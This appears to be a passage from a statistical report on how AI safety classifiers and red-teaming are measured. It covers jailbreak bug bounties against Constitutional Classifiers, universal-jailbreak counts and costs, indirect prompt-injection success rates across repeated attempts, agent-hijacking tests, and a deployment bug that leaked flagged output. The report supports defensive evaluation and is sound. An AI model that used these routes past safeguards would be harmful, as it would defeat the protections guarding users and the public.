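An exchange that scores just below the blocking threshold is more likely to be harmful than one that scores near zero, so it helps to look for misses near the threshold. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the unflagged traffic into bands by score, takes a random sample from each band and uses it to estimate the number of misses in that band.

Suppose the classifier in the example actually missed 100 harmful exchanges, most of them narrowly, and the developer can again afford 2,000 reviews.

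| Score | Exchanges | Actual misses | Reviewed | Misses found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 9,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 9 | 500 | 0.05 |
| Low | 900,000 | 1 | 500 | less than 0.001 |

A simple random sample of 2,000 would contain 0.2 misses on average, and about four in five such samples would contain none. The stratified sample will typically contain about ten, all from the top band. Reviewers read one in nine exchanges in that band, so ten misses in the sample correspond to an estimated 90 in all and a miss rate of 90/690, or 13%. The true rate is 100/700, or 14%.

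Poor scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the developer weights each band by its real size. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) found in simulations that it takes much less work to estimate what share of a platform's harmful content its moderation catches when content is sampled by classifier score.

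Stratified sampling is weaker at ruling out the worst case. The developer reviewed only 500 of the 900,000 low-scoring exchanges, and finding nothing harmful in those 500 is compatible with up to 5,400 harmful exchanges among the 900,000, compared with an upper limit of 1,500 from simple random sampling. To rule out that many, the developer needs some other reason to believe that low-scoring exchanges are nearly always harmless. That belief is hard to justify for deliberate attacks, since a successful attack may be one that gets a low score.

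Even a sample chosen to include many failures may contain too few for a precise estimate. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) tests programs that scan records of AI agents' work for violations. For each benchmark, the researchers aimed to review 25 records that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it hadn't. They still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of the share of violations that the scanners caught had wide confidence intervals.

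Pinterest's system uses a continuous version of the same idea. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from the company's safety models. Each view of a selected item is weighted in inverse proportion to that chance, so if one item was 50 times as likely to be selected as another, each of its views gets a fiftieth of the weight. Every item has at least a small chance of selection, including new items without a score. Dobi and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the risk score, because an occasional violating item with a low score would get a very large weight and could dominate the day's estimate.

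### Prevalence on online platforms

Online platforms have the most experience with this kind of sampling. They mainly use it to measure prevalence, the share of content or of views that breaks their rules. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube estimates its violative view rate, the share of all views that went to violating videos, by sampling views and having reviewers judge the videos. The rate excludes spam. Counting views gives more weight to violating videos that more people watched.

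*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google commissioned and paid for, describes how YouTube samples views. YouTube divides views into four bands by classifier score and puts videos without a score, such as very recent uploads, in a fifth. It samples thousands of views a day and adjusts the number from each band daily, based on violation rates over the previous 90 days. From the start of 2020 to early 2021, the quarterly violative view rate stayed between 0.17% and 0.20%, with a margin of error of at most 0.015 percentage points. The margin covers only sampling error. Barnett judged the method sound, but he had no access to the underlying data and did not assess the reviewers' accuracy.

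Barnett also calculated how precise the method would be on a hypothetical population in which 0.2% of views are violating. With 4,000 sampled views, the standard deviation of the daily estimate is 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 6,800 views to be as precise. The gain is modest because the lowest-risk band contains 80% of all views and a fifth of the violating ones, so YouTube would have to draw about half its sample from that band.

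Prevalence leaves out the harmful content that the platform caught, so it differs from a miss rate. Wei and colleagues show how to connect the two. If users upload 10 million posts and 0.5% of them break the rules, there are 50,000 violations. If the platform removes 40,000 of those, it misses 10,000, a miss rate of 20%. Another platform could also leave 10,000 violating posts online but have a miss rate of 90%, if its users uploaded far fewer violating posts.

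The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't define accuracy, so each platform can choose the measure that makes it look good. They recommend precision and recall instead of the share of correct decisions.

The choice of denominator can also make errors look small. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that wrongful removals were less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, out of hundreds of billions of items. On 200 billion items, a rate of 0.05% would mean 100 million wrongful removals. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, could still be almost anything, because it also depends on how many items Meta removed in total.

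Prevalence can rise without any change in what people upload or watch. YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* attributes a slight increase in the violative view rate to the stricter rules. Meta has announced that future reports will use AI tools to help measure prevalence, so the new method may account for some of the next change in its figures.

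### OpenAI's measurements of mental-health conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) combines estimates from real traffic with results from a test set and expert review. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. It then measured how often the model's responses in three kinds of conversation fell short of the behaviour it wanted.

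| | Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Reduction in undesired responses in real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Undesired responses on the test set, before and after | 73%, 8% | 23%, 9% | 50%, 3% |
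| Reduction according to clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The test-set rates are one minus the compliance scores that OpenAI published. Each test set has more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI selected because they were likely to produce bad responses. An automated judge scored the responses. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic, so the 8% for psychosis and mania doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT mishandles such conversations in practice.

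The real-traffic figures don't supply that estimate either, because they are relative. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If 0.01% of a billion messages show signs of psychosis or mania, 3,500 of those 100,000 messages would get an undesired response in the first case and 350 in the second.

The reductions measured in real traffic, on the test set and by clinicians cannot be averaged into one measure of improvement. On the test set, undesired responses fell by 89% for psychosis and mania, 61% for self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance, a ranking that does not fully match that of either other method. The baselines also differ: OpenAI compared the update with an August version of GPT-5 in real traffic and with the previous GPT-5 model on the test set, while the clinicians compared it with an older model, GPT-4o. The clinicians reviewed between 507 and 677 responses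 in each area, all from difficult conversations.

The real-traffic estimates also depend on finding the relevant conversations. OpenAI notes that these conversations are so rare that a detection system has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of them, and that small changes in measurement can change the figures a lot. If the system misses a conversation, the response to it is left out of both the numerator and the denominator of the error rate. In a later post about context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI says that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages. If the system tends to miss conversations with subtle signs, and the model responds worse in them, the measured error rate will be too low.

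### What traffic samples leave out

Users who agree to share their data may misuse a system less often than other users, because people who plan to misuse it have an obvious reason not to opt in. Suppose 10% of users opt in, and harmful exchanges make up 0.01% of their traffic and 0.11% of everyone else's. The true base rate is then 0.1%, but the estimate from the opted-in sample is about 0.01%, and reading more exchanges from that sample won't correct it.

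A company can easily study its own employees because it can read their sessions and ask them what they intended. Cursor's everyday cases and Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions both came from staff sessions. Such samples can show how often an agent causes harm by accident during that kind of work. They contain few deliberate attacks, and even a false positive rate measured on them may not apply to customers who do different work.

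Traffic also changes after release. Suppose a classifier catches 600 harmful exchanges a month and misses ten, all using the same new trick, for a miss rate of 1.6%. If somebody then publishes the trick and a thousand exchanges a month use it, the miss rate rises to 62.5%, although the classifier hasn't changed. Frequent sampling can detect such a change, but only if the developer gives enough weight to recent data. Barnett suggested that YouTube consider adjusting its samples according to the last 30 days instead of the last 90, because a longer average can hide a rapid change.

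A larger or more recent sample doesn't help with attacks that leave no recognisable trace. Someone might divide a harmful project into questions that each look innocent and ask them from separate accounts. Reviewers who draw one of those exchanges will label it harmless, and the developer will count the classifier as correct for allowing it. Red-teamers, by contrast, know which of their inputs were attacks.

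## Red-teaming as a search for failures

Red-teamers search for inputs that make the system fail, rather than choosing inputs at random. They drop the ideas that don't work and build on the ones that nearly do. Their results therefore depend on their skill, time, pay and feedback, and on when they stop, as well as on the system.

### Search and random sampling

Suppose one in 10,000 of the prompts that people might plausibly write gets past a classifier. An evaluator who draws 1,000 of these prompts at random will probably find no failures. A skilled red-teamer may find one within 50 attempts, because each failed attempt gives some information about what to try next. The resulting 2% success rate is not an estimate of the one-in-10,000 rate. If the red-teamer then sends the working prompt 50 more times and it works every time, the success rate rises to 51%, although the classifier is no weaker.

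The stopping rule can bias the rate even when the attempts are random. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, and the red-teamer stops at the first success and reports one divided by the number of attempts. Some red-teamers will get lucky on the third attempt and report 33%. If the true rate is *r*, the average reported rate is

*r* × ln(1/*r*) / (1 − *r*)

For a true rate of 1%, this comes to about 4.7%. Fixing the number of attempts in advance removes the bias.

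In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured how much expertise changes the result. Their organisation, FAR.AI, assembled a pool of 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which combine into more than 100 million attacks. They tested 1,000 random combinations on several models, and then 500 chosen with expert guidance. They called a combination universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous domains.

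| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Both of Gemini's rates are correct. The 1.8% estimates what share of the pool works against it, while the 46% also reflects how well the experts chose. The ten combinations of Grok or Gemini with a domain still ranked almost identically by average success rate in the two searches, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A random search can therefore help a developer decide what to fix first, even if it greatly understates what an expert would achieve.

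By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations is compatible with a true share of up to 0.3%, or 300,000 working attacks in a pool of 100 million. The expert search also found none, which makes so large a number less likely, but it wasn't a random sample, so the rule of three doesn't apply to its result.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate estimates something definite only under a stated threat model, which specifies what counts as success, the attackers' goals, and the conditions they work under, including their resources and information. Evaluators can usually list the goals and the success criterion. The conditions are harder to describe for a human red team because they include how much the participants already knew and how hard they tried.

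### Static attack sets and adaptive attackers

A static attack set is a fixed list of attacks, while an adaptive attacker changes the attack based on how the system responds. Attacks written by a program can be either kind. Timm and colleagues call a method static if a model rewrites a prompt once without seeing the target's answer, and dynamic (their word for adaptive) if it queries the target repeatedly and adjusts. They left dynamic methods out of their first edition because these are often more complex and expensive, so the zeros for Claude and GPT don't measure how either system handles adaptive attacks.

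A static attack set makes it easy to compare two versions of a system. Its weakness is that whoever wrote the attacks did not see this system's responses and often wrote them for a different target. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

Attacks written by adaptive attackers become a static test when evaluators replay them. Sharma and colleagues took a random 10% of the queries that red-teamers had sent to a prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and ran them against several setups. The queries succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against a model with ordinary safety training. Adding a classifier that screens inputs reduced the success rate to 2%, and also screening outputs reduced it to 0.5%.

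The 16% is low for a model with no safety training. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the red-teamers changing the meaning of the forbidden questions to get them past the safeguards, so that even a fully cooperative model often gave no harmful answer. An improved version of the classifiers did even better on these queries, but Sharma and colleagues caution that the result may not be representative because nobody had targeted that version. People attacking it would have learned from its refusals and written different prompts.

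### Measures of effort

A red team's success rate depends heavily on how it searches, so many reports state how much effort a success took. Suppose ten red-teamers each have 50 hours and send 100 queries an hour. One finds a serious jailbreak after 30 hours and stops, while the other nine use all their time and find nothing. Together they spend 480 hours and send 48,000 queries to find one serious jailbreak.

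| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time the successful red-teamer needed | 30 hours |
| Total hours per success | 480 |
| Successes per thousand queries | 0.02 |
| Share of participants who succeeded | 10% |
| Serious jailbreak found | Yes |

The 30-hour figure excludes the time spent by everyone who failed. If the developer had recruited 90 more people who also found nothing, the time to success would still be 30 hours, but the total hours per success would be nearly 5,000. An average of discovery times has the same flaw because it covers only successful searches.

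The number of successes per thousand queries accounts for failed searches, but it also depends on how red-teamers work. One might think for an hour and send five careful prompts, while another uses a script to send thousands of variations. The scripted queries can lower the rate for the whole campaign even though the system is no safer.

The simplest measure, and often the headline result, is whether anyone found a universal jailbreak, which is one prompting strategy that works on most or all forbidden questions in a domain. More searching can turn a "no" into a "yes" but never the reverse, so a "no" means little unless readers know how much searching was done and how good it was. A "yes" also depends on what evaluators count as universal. Timm and colleagues require success more than 75% of the time in one domain, while Anthropic's red-teaming programmes have asked for answers to every question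 on a list.

The difficulty of finding a failure can also be measured in money. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one universal jailbreak with their random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the models where they found none, they can give only a lower limit on the cost. These estimates are easy to compare with an attacker's budget, but they apply to one toolkit and its running costs. The cost might be lower for an attacker with a better method and far higher for one without the toolkit.

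### The Constitutional Classifiers tests of 2025

Anthropic tested more than one version of its first Constitutional Classifiers, in several settings. For the prototype, it ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. They had to use a single jailbreak to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

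An answer passed if its score for detail was at least half the average for a model without safeguards. Anthropic explained the system's architecture to the participants and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak answered. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants earned their money as soon as an answer reached the passing score, so stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

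None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, but nine passed on at least seven. If Anthropic had required only seven passes for a universal jailbreak, the programme would have found nine instead of none. If Anthropic had required answers as detailed as those of a model without safeguards, the best report would have passed on only five questions.

One report at first seemed to succeed on all ten, but it relied on a bug that let participants receive a little more text after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it, because the fault lay in the deployment and not in the classifiers. That is right for measuring the classifiers, but a measurement of the whole system should include it, because someone attacking a live product with the same bug would still have got the text.

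The time participants spent on the programme, usually given as "over 3,000 hours", is also an estimate. Sharma and colleagues calculated it from when participants sent queries, adjusted to match the hours that some of them reported in a survey. They estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the published figure is near the low end. Participants may have overstated their hours, which would make the whole range too high.

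The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to deploy. Anthropic then built an updated version with a different set of rules, covering only chemical weapons, and tested it on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. According to Anthropic, 86% of the prompts succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The prompts probably aren't independent, since they apply overlapping techniques to the same ten questions, so the sampling error on the 4.4% is probably larger than the roughly 0.4 percentage points it would be for independent prompts.

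The 4.4% is a rate per attempt. About 440 attempts succeeded, and these could include successes on all ten questions. Anthropic had also filtered the prompts, keeping only those that drew a harmful answer from a model without safety training. This helps explain why a model with only ordinary safety training let through 86% of these prompts but only 14% of the replayed red-team queries, although the model versions and grading also differed.

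To check whether the updated version refused ordinary users more often, Anthropic ran it on 5,000 conversations from real traffic. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. This increase was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. In one week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats with it. Four participants got through all eight questions, all on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

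If the demo had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody cleared all eight questions. Two days after the start, Anthropic also announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to clear all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The prizes, the extra time or both may have contributed to the later successes.

Anthropic notes two ways the demo was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader quickly told participants whether an answer contained enough detail, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal operation it could watch for people who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and fix the weaknesses those people find.

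The one universal jailbreak supports several very different figures.

| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of participants | 1 of 339, or 0.3% |
| Share of chats | 1 of 300,000, or about 0.0003% |
| Effort | One in about 3,700 hours |
| State of the system | Broken |

The share of participants who succeeded is the best guide to how many people of this kind could break the system in a week. Even that share may be too high, because the participant count apparently leaves out people who tried and failed at the first question. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing that question, the same as the number of participants. The share of chats that succeeded has little practical meaning, since most chats were steps in a search or early failures. For a developer who worries that one person will publish a working method for others to copy, the relevant result is that someone broke the system.

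Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in the prototype and one in the demo system, but that difference is hardly evidence that the prototype was stronger. If universal jailbreaks turn up on average once in 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour search has a 44% chance of finding none. The prototype may well have been stronger, given how much it refused.

A summary of "the first Constitutional Classifiers" can easily combine results that belong to different versions.

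| Result | System | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | Prototype that refused about 44% of traffic | Paid red-teaming |
| Attack success down from 86% to 4.4% | Updated version for chemical weapons | Static attack set |
| Refusals up 0.38 points | Same updated version | Sample of traffic |
| One universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours | Public demo for chemical weapons | Open red-teaming |

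Quoting the prototype's clean record with the small rise in refusals would describe a system that Anthropic never tested. Anthropic's post introducing the successor system, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, describes the first generation by the fall from 86% to 4.4%, the 0.38% increase in refusals and one universal jailbreak in a bug bounty. It doesn't mention the prototype.

### The four systems of the 2026 paper

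The successor paper by Cunningham and colleagues compares four systems. The "last-generation" system is a new implementation of the 2025 design, with separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. The "exchange classifier" evaluates outputs together with the inputs that led to them. The "two-stage" system sends only suspicious exchanges to the classifier that uses more compute. The "production-grade" system reduces the compute needed for the first stage by using signals from inside the guarded model.

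Cunningham and colleagues count high-risk vulnerabilities, which they define as attacks that get a system to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail score of a model without safeguards. They divide this count by the number of queries because the four systems received different amounts of red-teaming.

Counts this small have wide confidence intervals. When events are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count for a given average. The 95% confidence interval for the average is about 6.9 to 22.2 for a count of 13, and about 0.03 to 5.6 for a count of one. Dividing these bounds by the thousands of queries gives the intervals below.

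| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production-grade | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The production-grade system's rate is little more than a quarter of the last-generation system's, but their intervals mostly overlap. Overlap alone doesn't prove that two rates are the same, so it is better to compare them directly. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the 14 vulnerabilities found in them would be expected to split in proportion to the queries each received, and the production-grade system would have one or none of them about 15% of the time. Under the same assumption, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of 15 about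 25% of the time.

Combining the three newer systems makes the evidence somewhat stronger. Red-teamers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to these systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. If the old and newer systems were equally vulnerable, the probability of a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would be about 4%. But this calculation treats the discoveries as independent. If one skilled person found several of the 13, or several red-teamers built on the same idea, the true uncertainty is larger.

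The number of universal jailbreaks is even less conclusive. Four of the 13 attacks on the last-generation system got it to answer all eight questions, while no attack on the production-grade system did. But at the last-generation rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and would produce none about a third of the time.

Discovery times also need careful interpretation. The red-teamer who found the production-grade system's only vulnerability reported 30 hours of work, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the whole campaign took 1,736 hours. They note that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time among the four systems. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than the only discovery in another campaign, even if both systems are equally hard to break. Cunningham and colleagues prefer the rate per query because the other measures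 depend more on the amount of red-teaming.

The campaigns also differed in ways that no interval accounts for. For the two-stage and production-grade systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions with their grading criteria. They also raised the top payment to $35,000, increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks and reduced those for attacks that answered fewer questions. Clearer guidance and higher top prizes could have helped red-teamers find more successful attacks. Lower rewards for partial successes could have led them to report fewer attacks that answered six or seven questions, which would lower the count even if the classifiers had not improved.

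Even the number of queries depends partly on the system under test. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, in order to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. The same people sending the same queries could therefore produce different totals for a strict classifier and a lenient one.

The results for the two-stage system depended heavily on who was searching. In 569,000 queries, the bounty's participants found no jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as a model without safeguards would. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The count of five vulnerabilities excludes these jailbreaks. In the paper's conference abstract, Cunningham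 and colleagues call the two-stage version "production-grade" and present the bounty result as protection against universal jailbreaks, so someone who reads only the abstract could mistake this version for the stronger system that now has that name.

The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the production-grade system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, and Anthropic describes the change as an 87% drop. But the paper's table lists a rate of 0.073% for the last-generation system, the same one that had 13 vulnerabilities, and the drop from that rate is about 32%. The exchange classifier and the two-stage system refused less often than the production-grade system, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

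The 0.38% is a poor baseline because it is an increase in the refusal rate rather than the rate itself, rests on 19 conversations, and comes from classifiers with different rules and thresholds. The 0.073% is a closer match to the new system's 0.05%. Both are shares of production traffic for systems in the same comparison, although the 0.073% comes from different traffic, recorded in the first week after deployment. Only the 0.073% belongs to a system in the vulnerability table. Compared with that system, the new one had about a third fewer refusals and a lower rate of discovered vulnerabilities, though the latter difference could be due to chance.

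## Attempts, actions and sessions as units

Suppose 100 users each run ten sessions with a coding agent. In each session the agent takes 200 actions (tool calls such as running a command or editing a file), all of them harmless. The permission classifier wrongly blocks 1,000 of the 200,000 actions, in 300 sessions belonging to 60 users. The false positive rate is 0.5% per action, but the classifier has interrupted 30% of sessions and 60% of users. The rate per action can be used to compare two classifiers on the same actions, but deciding whether users will put up with the interruptions requires the rate per session or per user.

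### From one attempt to many

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The same formula works for false alarms. If each action has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, a session of 200 actions has a 63% chance of at least one.

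| Chance per attempt or action | At least one in 10 | At least one in 100 | At least one in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

The 63% holds only if false alarms are independent, and they may well cluster. A project may rely on an unusual command that the classifier always blocks, or the agent may retry a blocked action with slight changes. In the opening example, the 1,000 false alarms fell in 300 of the 1,000 sessions. The same number could have fallen in just five sessions, with every action blocked, or once in every session. A rate of 0.5% per action could therefore mean interrupting anywhere from 0.5% to 100% of sessions.

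Variation in session length matters too. If half the sessions have 20 actions and half have 380, the average is still 200, but independent false alarms would interrupt only 47% of sessions.

Rare harm adds up in the same way. The hypothetical classifier in the first two-by-two table let through ten harmful actions in 100,000. If such misses are independent, a session of 200 actions has a 2% chance of containing one, and a user who runs 50 of these sessions has a 63% chance of at least one miss.

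A different formula applies when an attack succeeds only if several harmful actions all get past the classifier. If the classifier misses each action 20% of the time, independently, all three actions in a three-action attack get through 0.8% of the time (0.2³), while at least one gets through 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). To convert a miss rate per action into a rate per attack, an evaluator has to know whether a single missed action is enough to do the harm.

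### The spread of success over goals

If 10% of attempts succeed on average across an attacker's goals, the attacker could reach anywhere from 10% to 65% of the goals with ten attempts at each.

| How success is spread | Goals reached in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal succeeds 10% of the time | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| Half the goals succeed 20% of the time, the rest never | 10% | 45% | 50% |
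| One goal in ten always succeeds, the rest never | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The results differ because a second success at the same goal doesn't add to the number of goals reached. If each attempt at goal *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ*, the at-least-one-in-*k* rate is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ over all goals. For a given overall rate per attempt *p*, this average is highest when every goal is equally easy, so its upper limit is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Its lower limit is *p*.

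Both limits assume that the chance of achieving a goal stays the same from one attempt to the next. An adaptive attacker might succeed 1% of the time on the first attempt and 30% on the tenth, so a calculation based on first attempts would greatly underestimate the attacker's success.

### Repeated attempts in system cards

Anthropic publishes rates per attempt and per scenario in its system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that accompany its new models. The card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) covers tests of indirect prompt injection in three kinds of work. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each coding scenario and each computer-use scenario, in which the agent operates a graphical interface. In browser scenarios, the model faced each attack from professional red-teamers ten times. The figures below are for the model with extended reasoning and no additional safeguards.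 The last column shows the simple formula's prediction if all scenarios were equally vulnerable.

| | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Prediction for equal scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 27 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 9 of 14 |
| Browser use | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) | about 40 of 129 |

Coding and computer use have nearly the same attack success rate per attempt, but the attacker succeeded at least once in a third of the coding scenarios and in only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. The computer-use rate of 0.54% comes from 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in that one scenario, where 7.5% of attempts succeeded. With so few scenarios, the true share of similar computer-use scenarios in which the attacker would succeed could be as high as about 31%, so part of the difference from coding may be due to chance.

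An evaluator who knows how many attempts succeeded in each scenario can calculate the success rate for a smaller number of attempts. If the evaluator picked ten of the 200 attempts in each scenario at random, they would include at least one success 55% of the time in the vulnerable scenario and never in the others, which averages 3.9% over the 14 scenarios. Putting 0.54% into the simple formula would give 5.3%.

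The choice of unit can also change which model looks safer. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), Anthropic reports that 7.03% of attack attempts in coding settings succeeded against that model and 2.34% against the older Opus 4.7, both with extended reasoning and no safeguards. But when the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, at least one attempt succeeded in 57.5% of scenarios with Opus 4.8 and 60% with Opus 4.7.

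Adding safeguards to Opus 4.8 in computer use lowered the attack success rate per attempt from 7.14% to 5.11% but raised the share of scenarios with at least one success from 50% to 57%. The rise came from one scenario, in which successes went from none in 200 attempts to one. Anthropic doesn't consider this change statistically significant. The share of scenarios with at least one success is always sensitive to single successes, especially when there are few scenarios.

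The May card presents the 7.03% as the success rate after one attempt, but the card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) describes the same figure as the share of all attempts that succeeded. If an attacker improves with practice, first attempts would succeed less often than attempts overall.

How many attempts a real attacker would get is a separate question. Anthropic calls its tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are targeting and risk detection each time they try. Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of success, and each failed attempt has a chance *d* of getting the attacker caught and shut out. The chance of succeeding before being caught is

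*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*]

With *p* at 0.5% and *d* at 5%, this is about 9%, compared with 63% for an attacker who can make 200 attempts undisturbed.

Anthropic has also reported results at one, ten and 100 attempts on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, which consists of attacks that worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for that older model. If all goals were equally easy, a rate of 4.7% per attempt would become 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. That is close to the measured rate at ten attempts but far too high at 100, as one would expect if attacks succeed quickly on some goals and almost never on others. Conversely, a reader who applied the same formula to the 63% alone would infer a rate of 1% per attempt, about a fifth of the measured rate.

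For Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 9.6% after 100 attempts on Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark. The automated attacker's rate after 200 coding attempts was 57.5%. The number of attempts explains little of this gap. If the chance of success at each goal stayed the same, doubling the attempts on the benchmark could have raised 9.6% to at most about 18%. The different attacks and scenarios must account for most of the rest.

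Anthropic has since retired this benchmark because its models had nearly reached the best possible score. The replacement has 28 scenarios and gives rates at one, ten and 15 attempts. According to Anthropic, attacks on Opus 5 succeed 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol is therefore about 15 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 at one attempt but ten times as vulnerable at 15, so such comparisons need to state the number of attempts. Sol's public version may also have had safeguards, while the Claude models ran without any.

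In 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers. Only Anthropic's included results for repeated prompt injection attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score.

An "attempt" can mean either an attack that was planted or one that the agent encountered. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic counts browser attacks only if the agent encountered them, since an agent that takes a different route through a website may never see the hidden text. If red-teamers plant 100 injections and the agent sees 40 and obeys 4, the attack success rate is 10% of encountered attacks but 4% of planted ones. In the later browser tests, the evaluators chose scenarios in which the agent always sees the attack, so the two rates are equal.

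Rules for participants also affect the count. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 card describes a prize contest in which each red-teamer could submit at most one successful attack per scenario and model. The reported success rate against Sonnet 5 was 0.19% of attempts. The limit kept participants from raising that rate by resubmitting an attack that worked.

### The US government's agent-hijacking tests

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, shows that new attacks and repeated attempts can both raise a measured attack success rate. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested agents running on an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces and services. In each scenario, the agent encounters an indirect prompt injection while working on a legitimate task. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes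 the attacker's task.

The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of scenarios. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the legitimate tasks and tested them on the others. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81%. The model and the unit were the same, so the increase came from better attacks. The 81% isn't merely the result of tailoring the attack to the test tasks, because the testers hadn't used those tasks to develop it.

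In a separate analysis of five attackers' tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The attacks stayed the same, but the unit changed. If every case had a 57% chance of success per attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. But on average, about a fifth of the cases had no successful attempt in 25.

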